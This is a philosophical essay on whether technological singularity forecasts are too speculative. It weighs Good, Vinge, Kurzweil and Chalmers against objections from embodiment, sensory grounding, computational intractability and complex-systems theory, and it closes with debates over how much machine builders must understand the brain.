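# Is the technological singularity too speculative? The objections from embodiment and biological cognition, and the case for extrapolating from machine learning progress

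## What singularity forecasts claim, and what it means to call them speculative

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Most accounts attribute it to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and each generation arrives sooner or improves more than the last. Several writers have predicted when it will happen, usually by extending a measured trend. Early forecasts used the speed of computer chips, while more recent ones use the test results of AI systems. Critics call these forecasts speculative. Some object that forecasters ignore what living bodies and brains contribute to intelligence, and others that they extend the trends far beyond the data. Defenders reply that machine learning has improved along measurable trends for years, and that extrapolating those trends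 has often predicted progress better than arguments about what machines cannot do.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The term "singularity" predates the argument for one. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman machines.

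The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defining it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design machines better than people do. Since people were able to build the first one, a better designer could build something better, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He also thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, so the criticism that forecasters ignore biology does not fit him well.

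Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its current name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people have to discard their existing models of the future. It lists four routes to that point: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge estimated the date from that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

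Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Single neurons might compute far more than most people suppose, in which case the computers of 1992 fell short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it, and the runaway would never start.

The most ambitious version comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which people use the products of each stage to make the next. Kurzweil argued that this makes progress exponential, and that the rate of growth also rises because success attracts more resources. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. His best evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century.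 Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He considered Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, only the fifth method in the series. He expected it to end no later than 2019 and expected speed per dollar to keep growing exponentially afterward.

He then made the much larger claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. One can reproduce the figure by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has a way to measure "years of progress", whereas anyone can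 look up the price and speed of a computer.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, with people merging with their technology. He expected growth to look vertical before the middle of the century, though it would stay finite. He dated the singularity to 2045, as The Independent's *Google’s AI prophet fast tracks singularity prediction* recounts. He told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had already predicted 2029 as the date for a machine that can do anything a human can.

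### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

None of this was in a form that a philosopher could easily attack, and David Chalmers set out to supply one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

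1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

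Chalmers gave two arguments for the opening premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate such machines closely, and a simulation that reproduces human behaviour would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to manage it faster. The step to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. Copying a brain may not lead to AI+, since a better copy is only a more faithful one, but the makers of a learning program can improve its learning procedure or run it for longer. Chalmers called methods that can be improved in this way extendible.

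The step to AI++ repeats Good's argument, and Chalmers identified the assumption it depends on. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than its maker, capability grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation, the total improvement approaches only about 21%, however many generations follow.

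Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he was inclined to accept the thesis. He argued that small differences among people already lead to large differences in what they design, and he compared Alan Turing, whom he credited with the computer, to an average person. This is only one example, and it overstates Turing's role, since he had predecessors and colleagues.

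Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those processors, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers granted that physics rules out infinite speed, but he saw little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

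He himself would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it somewhat more likely than not by 2100.

### Three claims under one word

In August 2026, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had both declared that the singularity had already arrived. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up". The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of those making the claim had defined what they meant.

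Marcus has a point, because the word "singularity" covers at least three claims. The *possibility claim* is that a non-living machine can match human intelligence. The *trend claim* is that past progress in machine ability supports projections of future ability. The *runaway claim* is that improvements made by machines will at some point speed up further improvement.

Someone can accept that such a machine is possible and still reject every projection of when it will come. For millennia, people could see from birds that flight was possible, but not when the aeroplane would be invented. Chalmers came close to this position in 2010. He argued that AI was achievable, but he thought software was the main bottleneck and hardware trends were a poor guide to when anyone would overcome it.

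The trend claim can likewise hold while the runaway claim fails. AI systems could improve steadily for twenty years because companies spend more each year on chips and researchers. The systems would overtake people at one task after another and help with the research, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last, and their help would only offset the added difficulty. Every forecast extrapolated from the trend would then come true without an intelligence explosion.

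A steady trend is therefore weak evidence for a runaway. If machines began to speed up their own improvement, progress would rise above the old trend line. We would expect the curve to keep its slope if no runaway had started, or if other things were slowing down by just enough to hide it. Kurzweil sees the singularity as a continuation of the existing acceleration, whereas Good thinks a new cause begins to operate when the ultraintelligent machine is switched on. Evidence against Kurzweil's curve therefore does not by itself refute Good's argument.

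### How a model is trained

I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil reasoned about computers in general. Recent versions of the argument from trends are about machine learning, and they use a few terms that need defining.

In machine learning, a person writes a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, instead of writing the program's rules directly as in older programs. The final values of the parameters determine how the finished program, called a model, behaves. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of parameters or more, and they start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The procedure compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows, uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would have reduced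 the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Any grammar or chemistry the model picks up is in the parameters because it improved the predictions, not because someone typed it in. Developers usually add further rounds in which the model attempts tasks, and the procedure makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or automatic checks approved.

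Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training on each word takes several operations per parameter, so in an ordinary design, doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of text roughly quadruples the compute.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers or an automatic check, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Because the set stays the same, researchers can compare models from different years, and many of the progress curves come from these comparisons. But a score cannot go above 100%, a model trained on the questions will score higher than it should, and skill at the test may not carry over to the work people care about.

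### Three charges within "too speculative"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann stated the general complaint most clearly in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), which begins by denying that technical progress has sped up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, could point mainly to computing and the contraceptive pill. Productivity does rise steeply after about 1750, but he attributed that to the spread of capitalism. Moore's law held partly because the chip industry adopted it as a road map and spent heavily to keep to it, and the industry's own engineers expected physical limits to end it.

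His best example is communication from the brain to a computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute this way, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Extrapolating from this, enthusiasts predicted that it would match the speed of speech by 2020. Their forecast left out the great concentration a user needs to send each bit. Removing that burden would take far better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, which a rising bit rate does not provide. Extrapolation can go wrong when the measured quantity improves but the obstacle lies in something nobody is measuring.

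Other parts of Nordmann's essay are weaker. Comparing two lifetimes by how much their inventions mattered is impressionistic, and it has little bearing on a narrow ability with a numerical record. Nordmann also accused believers of extending Moore's law indefinitely, but Kurzweil had published an expiry date for it seven years earlier. Kurzweil argued that when any one technology levels off (the S-curve), a successor takes over. But this is also an extrapolation, because it assumes that successors will keep arriving on time. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recall a worrying precedent for this reasoning. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams formulated a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he went on to predict that technical progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

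The charge that inference from past curves is unreliable therefore bears on the trend claim. It weakens Vinge's window and Kurzweil's dates but hardly affects Chalmers's argument, since he allowed that a singularity could take centuries and did not rely on the curves. Nordmann also objected that such visions distract the public from problems that technology is causing now. He may well be right, but that would not make the forecasts wrong.

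Another objection is that no evidence bears on the claim at all. This objection is strongest against the runaway claim, because in 2010 nobody could point to a machine doing AI research, let alone doing it better each year. Chalmers admitted that his discussion was "necessarily" speculative, but argued that stating the premises shows opponents what they have to deny and what denying it would commit them to. Stating them is also useful because at least one, that better designers produce proportionately better designs, is a factual claim. It is hard to measure, but data on how much research effort each improvement takes would count for or against it. Fisher and Severini go too far when they describe the prominent debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements rather than disagreements about the technologies themselves. Beliefs about history do shape what people expect, but anyone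 can check whether a given curve has held since it was drawn.

The remaining charge is that *the claim rests on a false picture of the mind*. It applies mainly to the possibility claim. Some critics hold that intelligence needs a living body, and others hold that brains do something no computer can. If either group is right, test scores might rise for years and still stop short of human ability, and we couldn't predict this by studying past scores.

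A milder form of the charge is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can explode. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week, object that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers anticipated this objection. His argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link from that capacity to others that people care about. An explosion in programming ability could then happen without general intelligence. Whether it would also increase scientific or military ability depends on how closely such abilities are linked in machines, which Chalmers left open. He also stipulated that, for the purposes of the argument, intelligence means a system's behaviour, regardless of what happens inside it. A critic who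 says that machines lack real understanding must therefore also argue that this lack would affect what they can do.

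## Arguments from philosophy and mathematics that machines cannot match living minds

Philosophers who hold that intelligence needs a body predict that a machine without one will fail at things people find easy, whatever may be true of its inner life. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Martin Heidegger, made the best-known case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers at the time mostly wrote facts and rules into their programs by hand, but Dreyfus thought much of what people know could never be written down this way. An experienced driver feels that the car is entering a bend too fast and slows down, without working through a rule about speed and curvature. A list of rules also doesn't settle which rule applies in a given situation, and adding a rule for choosing among them raises the same problem again. Dreyfus held that people avoid this regress because they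 are always in some situation, with a body that has skills and needs, so the few things that matter stand out to them.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, whom The Week quoted in August 2026 on the lack of a "single ladder" of intelligence, rely on the biological half of this idea. In their view, intelligence is inseparable from a living body with needs. The combined argument runs:

1. Human intelligence depends on know-how, meaning the ability to notice what matters in a situation and respond to it without consulting rules.
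2. People get this know-how from having a body that must cope with its surroundings, and things matter to them because that body has needs.
3. Nothing else could supply the same know-how.
4. A computer has no such body.
5. So a computer cannot match human intelligence.

The first two premises plausibly describe people. Premise 3 is in doubt because it concerns every possible mind, and we have only one highly intelligent species to generalise from. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defends 23 requirements for general intelligence, including a link between symbols and the world, but admits to working from a sample of one. To address this, Bakshi proposes keeping a requirement only if no system could be generally intelligent without it. That is the right test, but applying it to bodies requires evidence about systems that lack them.

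In 1972 Dreyfus could support premise 3 by elimination. The main alternative to a body was a set of handwritten rules, and the regress gave him good reason to think that rules would fail. Machine learning is another alternative. Nobody tells a language model which words in a passage bear on the next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it uses the relevant words. This may or may not amount to know-how, but the regress doesn't rule that out, because it starts from handwritten rules and the model isn't given any.

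Needs are harder to replace, though a chess program picks strong moves without needing to win, because its designers supplied the goal. A defender of Riemer and Peter can answer that the rules of chess define winning, whereas most of life has no such measure of success. How far goals and corrections from people can substitute for needs is an open question.

### What "needs a body" can mean

The claim that intelligence needs a body has at least three versions, and they differ a great deal in what they rule out.

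In the strongest version of the embodiment argument, a body is part of intelligence, much as legs are part of walking, so a computer in a data centre could never be intelligent, whatever it did. But a machine could outperform people without being intelligent in this sense, just as a car can travel faster than a person without walking. If a machine without a body designed better chips than any engineer, the chips would be just as good even if a critic refused to call the machine intelligent.

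A more modest version is that one needs a body only to *acquire* intelligence, which fits the fact that people who become completely paralysed can go on thinking. If this is true, developers face a real obstacle, but they would need to train only one system in a body because they could then copy the trained model. A machine might also be able to learn enough from the records of people who had bodies.

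Finally, a body may be necessary only for some tasks, such as nursing or repairing a roof. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it leaves mathematics and programming open to machines. Much of AI research is programming, so runaway improvement could still begin in software, although someone would have to build the chips and power stations.

Riemer and Peter need one of the two stronger versions, but their evidence, that AI fails at things any child can do, fits the weakest one equally well. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* agrees with them that intelligence is not a single quantity but draws a different conclusion. If machines have an unfamiliar mix of abilities, we should expect even the most capable of them to fail sometimes at tasks that seem easy to people. A silly mistake therefore does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does an excellent score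 on an IQ test show that it has any general intelligence.

### Thought without senses

Many recent versions of the argument are about the senses. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols inside a computer could come to mean anything. Harnad and others answered that symbols need a causal link to the world through the senses. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this point to language models, arguing that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test because it cannot connect its output to the world.

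In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, first given as a lecture in January 2023, Chalmers (2024) disputed the general premise behind such arguments, that nothing can think unless it has at some time been able to sense. He counted awareness of one's own body as a sense, and thought his reply worked equally well against the claim that thinking requires movement.

Chalmers's counterexample is the "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything and cannot even form mental images. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in mid-air with his sight covered and his limbs apart, and held that the man would still affirm his own existence. Avicenna's man has senses, even if he is not using them, so Chalmers imagined an AI system with none, which thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes.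 This description doesn't seem contradictory, and Chalmers holds that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise.

He then looked for such reasons in five theories, which tie thought to sensory images, the thinker's environment, tools such as notebooks, the body, or physical action. Each theory has a weak version, in which *some* thoughts depend on that factor, and a strong version, in which *all* thoughts do. Only a strong version would rule out the pure thinker, and Chalmers found the weak ones much more plausible. For example, the concept of red may well depend on having seen something red, but the concept of two does not seem to depend on sight.

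Someone might still discover that all human thinking depends on a hidden process that requires senses. A machine without senses would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers suggested calling "schminking". But any proof the machine produced by schminking would still be a proof.

Philosophers dispute whether conceiving of something shows that it is possible, and Chalmers called his own arguments far from conclusive. The possibility of a pure thinker also doesn't help anyone build one. But the premise he attacked is universal, so a single possible exception would refute it. I think his argument defeats the strongest version of the embodiment claim, at least for abstract thought.

 

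Chalmers hardly disputed the claim about acquiring intelligence. He thought it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never become able to think. Language models have had help acquiring intelligence, because they train on text full of what people saw and felt, which he counted as indirect grounding.

He also conceded that a being without senses could not fully grasp concepts such as red, painful, loud, walking and dancing, and that it might lack part of our ordinary concept of space. It could know the structure of the physical world, as equations describe it, without knowing what anything looks like. Language would fill some of the gaps. A system that reads enough sentences about Barack Obama can plausibly think about him, as can people who know him only from newspapers, because a chain of other speakers connects the name to the man. Language would help less with understanding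 colour or riding a bicycle.

In *Do Language Models Require Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, his slides for a March 2023 debate, Chalmers (2023) also argued that models can perform well enough on cognitive tasks without sensory grounding. This claim is about test results and depends on experiments that compare models with and without access to images.

### Searle's room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room. He aimed this argument at what he called "strong AI", the thesis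 that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and not at "weak AI", the thesis that computers are useful for simulating and studying minds.

The disputed premise is that nothing in the room understands Chinese. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands it, even though the man does not. The singularity argument does not depend on settling this dispute. Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his thought experiment cannot show that machines will give worse ones, and Chalmers had defined intelligence by behaviour in 2010. If such a room could design a better room, and that room could design a better one still, there would be an intelligence explosion even if none of the rooms understood anything.

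In the 2023 slides, Chalmers distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He thought the language models of the time might have the behavior without the experience, and that at some point whether they "really" understand becomes a question about words.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on the brain in a jar

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet used embodiment to argue against runaway machine intelligence. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet described the brain as one piece of a broader system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture as a whole. The environment, he said, is currently the bottleneck, and human intelligence lies largely outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a better brain alone would achieve little more than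 the present one and could not set off Good's chain of ever better designers. Chollet has complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as something one can consider in isolation, like the height of a building.

History gives him some support. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and none of them designed a computer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, answered in December 2017 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He knew of no major technical voice in the field who claimed that problem-solving can happen without an environment. But some systems, he wrote, do well across a broad variety of environments, provided those environments have some order. The human brain outperforms those of other primates in many settings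 that natural selection never prepared it for. People can function even on the Moon, because past experience still helps them predict what will happen there.

Yudkowsky was right that depending on an environment does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chollet's case rests on the environment being a bottleneck. If achievement is the product of brain and environment, a brain twice as good achieves twice as much in the same surroundings. If achievement is limited by the weaker of the two, and that is the environment, a better brain achieves nothing more until the environment improves as well. Chollet needs something close to this second case. It cannot hold exactly, because scientists who share a laboratory and a library do not all achieve about the same.

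Unlike one clever person, a machine can also learn from much of what civilisation has written down and run as many copies at once. But a machine doing AI research would still have to wait for chips and for experiments to finish, and researchers can measure how much this slows the work. Chollet's objection is therefore still a reason to doubt that runaway self-improvement would get far on better software alone, though it has little bearing on whether a machine could match a person.

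He also cited the No Free Lunch theorem, but this argument is weaker. According to the theorem, no search method does better than blind guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the result trivial and thought that citing it to establish anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, but the problems people care about usually have one that a good method can exploit.

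### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

A much more elaborate argument has the same problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a program with human-like behaviour exists in principle, but they deny that engineers could find it.

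Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its cube. For an intractable problem no such method exists, and the steps may double each time the input grows by one unit. Cubing and doubling both give about a thousand steps for an input of 10 units, but for 100 units cubing gives a million steps and doubling gives about 10³⁰.

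The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations paired with what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The finished program must fit within a given amount of memory. It only has to beat chance by a small margin, which the authors write as

$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

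Here *A* is the program, *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible responses and *B*ₛ is the set of responses a person might give in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like response at random. The margin *ε*(*n*) may shrink as the size *n* of the situations grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia's method can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of success meets a similar condition.

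The theorem is that even this undemanding task is intractable. Like other results of its kind, it assumes the standard conjecture that certain notoriously hard problems have no fast solution.

To prove it, van Rooij and colleagues show that Dr Ingenia's method would also solve a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Hirahara's problem, the solver receives examples that each pair a string of ones and zeros with a one-digit answer. The solver is also promised that either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss, and must say which is true. The solver could do this easily by running Dr Ingenia's method on the examples and testing whether the resulting program predicts fresh ones noticeably better than a coin toss. Since no tractable method can solve Hirahara's problem, Dr Ingenia's method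 cannot be tractable.

The paper concluded that any AI system built within the next few decades or so will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. It extended this conclusion to substantial parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning. It also argued that a mind cannot be built piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would mean solving the same intractable problem.

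Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the argument uses one symbol for two things. In the statement of the problem, the symbol stands for the distribution of what people do in various situations. In the proof, it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, and Dr Ingenia's method has to work on every one of them. These include answers produced by a cryptographic scrambling function, which is designed to hide the pattern. Computer scientists have long known that no fast method can learn everything of that sort. A method could fail on such distributions and still succeed on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Chess players, for example, make legal moves.

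Guerzhoy's test case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof works equally well if one replaces human behaviour with ImageNet labels, because no step uses a fact about people. It would then imply that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet researchers trained a network to do it well in 2012. The same proof would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which is easy to learn at any size. This second example addresses the possible objection that ImageNet has a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as problems grow.

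Van Rooij and colleagues were wrong to infer that their theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face. They made the problem easier by giving their hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, cleaner data and more freedom, but they may have made it far harder by letting the behaviour be arbitrary.

The proof might be repaired by arguing that human behaviour is close to arbitrary, because a person with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including a scrambling function. Guerzhoy doubted that people do carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than ones that already exist as computer code and could appear in the training data. The learning problem may also become easier if the data includes the steps written on paper, and artificial if it doesn't. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key that is missing from the data, but this has little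 to do with intelligence.

A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the assumptions that a learning method brings to its data. The network that succeeded on ImageNet had a design suited to pictures. Children learn to behave like people within a few years, presumably because evolution gave them a bias suited to the task. No theorem rules out an engineered equivalent, though engineers may never find one.

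The proof therefore depends on the premise that human behaviour can be treated as arbitrary, and that premise does not hold. Guerzhoy did not claim to have proved the opposite conclusion, and agreed with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. This weaker claim is correct, but a forecaster who gives probabilities does not need such a proof.

Even if the argument were successfully repaired, it would be about imitating people. A program that always found the best chess move would often play moves that no person would choose, and Dr Ingenia's standard would count those as errors. The authors also suggest that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This would be reasonable if the theorem applied, but otherwise it lets them discount any result that goes against them.

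### Complex systems and the limits of models

Guerzhoy remarked that whether a machine can learn from the past depends on the universe it is in, so anyone who thinks that such learning must fail in our universe needs evidence about it. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have tried to provide that evidence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) defends the thesis of their 2022 book that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Both are materialists. They argue that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence, which is a living organism in its natural and social surroundings. This system is "complex" in a technical sense, since it evolves, exchanges energy with its environment, responds to context and never settles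 into a fixed set of possible states.

The formal part of their case uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, because 1.05 is halfway between the two numbers. But a typical player has about one bad round for every good one, and each such pair multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the original stake, with almost all of it held by a few lucky players, while the typical player has about 0.5% of their stake.

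The usual guarantee that a machine learning model will do as well on new data as on its test data assumes that both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, and that life therefore keeps producing situations outside any distribution that developers could have sampled. On their view, even an excellent test result does not guarantee future performance.

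Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a model can lose it and still perform well. To establish impossibility, they would have to show that models *must* fail, and non-ergodicity alone does not show this. The gamble in their example is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. They admit that the example is simple, but their claim that real complex systems lack such regular patterns is far too strong. They also say that a bottle of water becomes non-ergodic when someone heats or shakes it. Nobody can track all the molecules, but any cook can say roughly when the water will boil.

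In an earlier exchange, *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compared a machine's emulation of the human mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only in part. Yet forecasts are useful and have improved for decades without a complete model of the atmosphere, so the argument needs the premise that a partial model of the mind can never be good enough. The paper's evidence for this is that thinking suffers when disease or drugs disrupt only part of the brain. But damage to a brain shows what that system needs, and another design may need something quite different, just as a digital watch keeps time without the gears that a mechanical clock needs.

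People also learn from a limited past in a changing world, which is a problem for the argument. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding adequately to such a world without preparation, and as materialists they accept that a physical system can do this. Evolution produced that system without a mathematical model of anything. They could answer that a computer can only run models, whereas a brain does not have to. But the computer's program does not have to be a model of a brain, and chess programs, for example, beat the best human players without simulating one.

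They also expect machines to fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where a token is a word or part of a word. Taken literally, this is false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20, so a long question is unlikely to appear word for word in the training data, and language models answer many such questions correctly. They presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty. Such novelty is a matter of degree, and experiments can measure how far a model can move from its training data before it fails. They concede that faults in today's benchmarks weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but aren't evidence that it is impossible.

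Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing against two quick arguments for AI. One relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. Some defenders of AI conclude that if intelligence is a function from situations to responses, some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem establishes only that the network exists, and gives no reason to think that training on finite data would find it. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that machine intelligence is achievable.

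The other argument, from physics, rests on David Deutsch's 1985 proposal that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, since a brain is such a system. Deutsch meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one could not meet his standard of perfect simulation. Landgrebe and Smith object that this is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, let alone everything around them. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system, so it could not predict an open environment. But a person also follows only one path and cannot predict an open environment, so a simulation would not need to do so to match human intelligence.

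In answering Deutsch, they claim only that nobody will ever obtain the right model of a complex system, not that the system would be uncomputable if someone knew its dynamics. This is a large concession, because it makes their impossibility thesis a prediction about what engineers and training procedures will find, which mathematics alone cannot establish. The figure of 10²⁶ particles matters only if thinking depends on the brain's physics at that level of detail. If it depends on how neurons fire and how strongly they are connected, a simulation would need far fewer numbers, and how many fewer is a question for neuroscience.

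## Measurements of the brain: how much it computes and how it learns

People already disagreed in 2011 about how much a machine builder must know about the brain. That year, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review*. Their main idea was a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that computer memory consists of billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and the environment have refined every neural circuit individually, so the brain gets harder to understand as people learn more about it.

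Allen argued that the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch, and that all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045, Kurzweil's date. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, summarises this argument and objects that its claims are only qualitative. Progress may be slow and much may remain to be done, but nobody can tell from this whether researchers will succeed by a particular year.

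Kurzweil replied that the genome is too small to specify a brain as intricate as Allen and Greaves supposed. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he had earlier estimated that the genome takes up 800 million bytes, or 23 million without its repetitions, while a list of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about a million times as much. He concluded that the genome must describe processes that begin with random wiring and then organise it. The science writer Matt Ridley found this persuasive, though he puts the smaller figure at 25 million bytes.

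The arithmetic does show that evolution cannot have set each connection separately, since 25 million bytes is only one bit for every 500,000 connections. But Allen and Greaves had mentioned the environment too, and experience can supply what the genome leaves out. Even a short recipe can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. The recipe also works only inside a living cell, which has a lot of machinery of its own.

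Kurzweil also held that engineers need not copy the brain's wiring. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) added that people can simulate systems they do not understand. Machine learning has since provided a better example than either Kurzweil or Cannon had. The program that trains a language model is short, the parameters it produces fill many billions of bytes, and nobody has to understand the parameters to produce them. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, quotes Allen and Greaves's claim that the software for a singularity requires a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Allen and Greaves may yet be right about a singularity, but developers have built programs that converse, translate and write code without that understanding.

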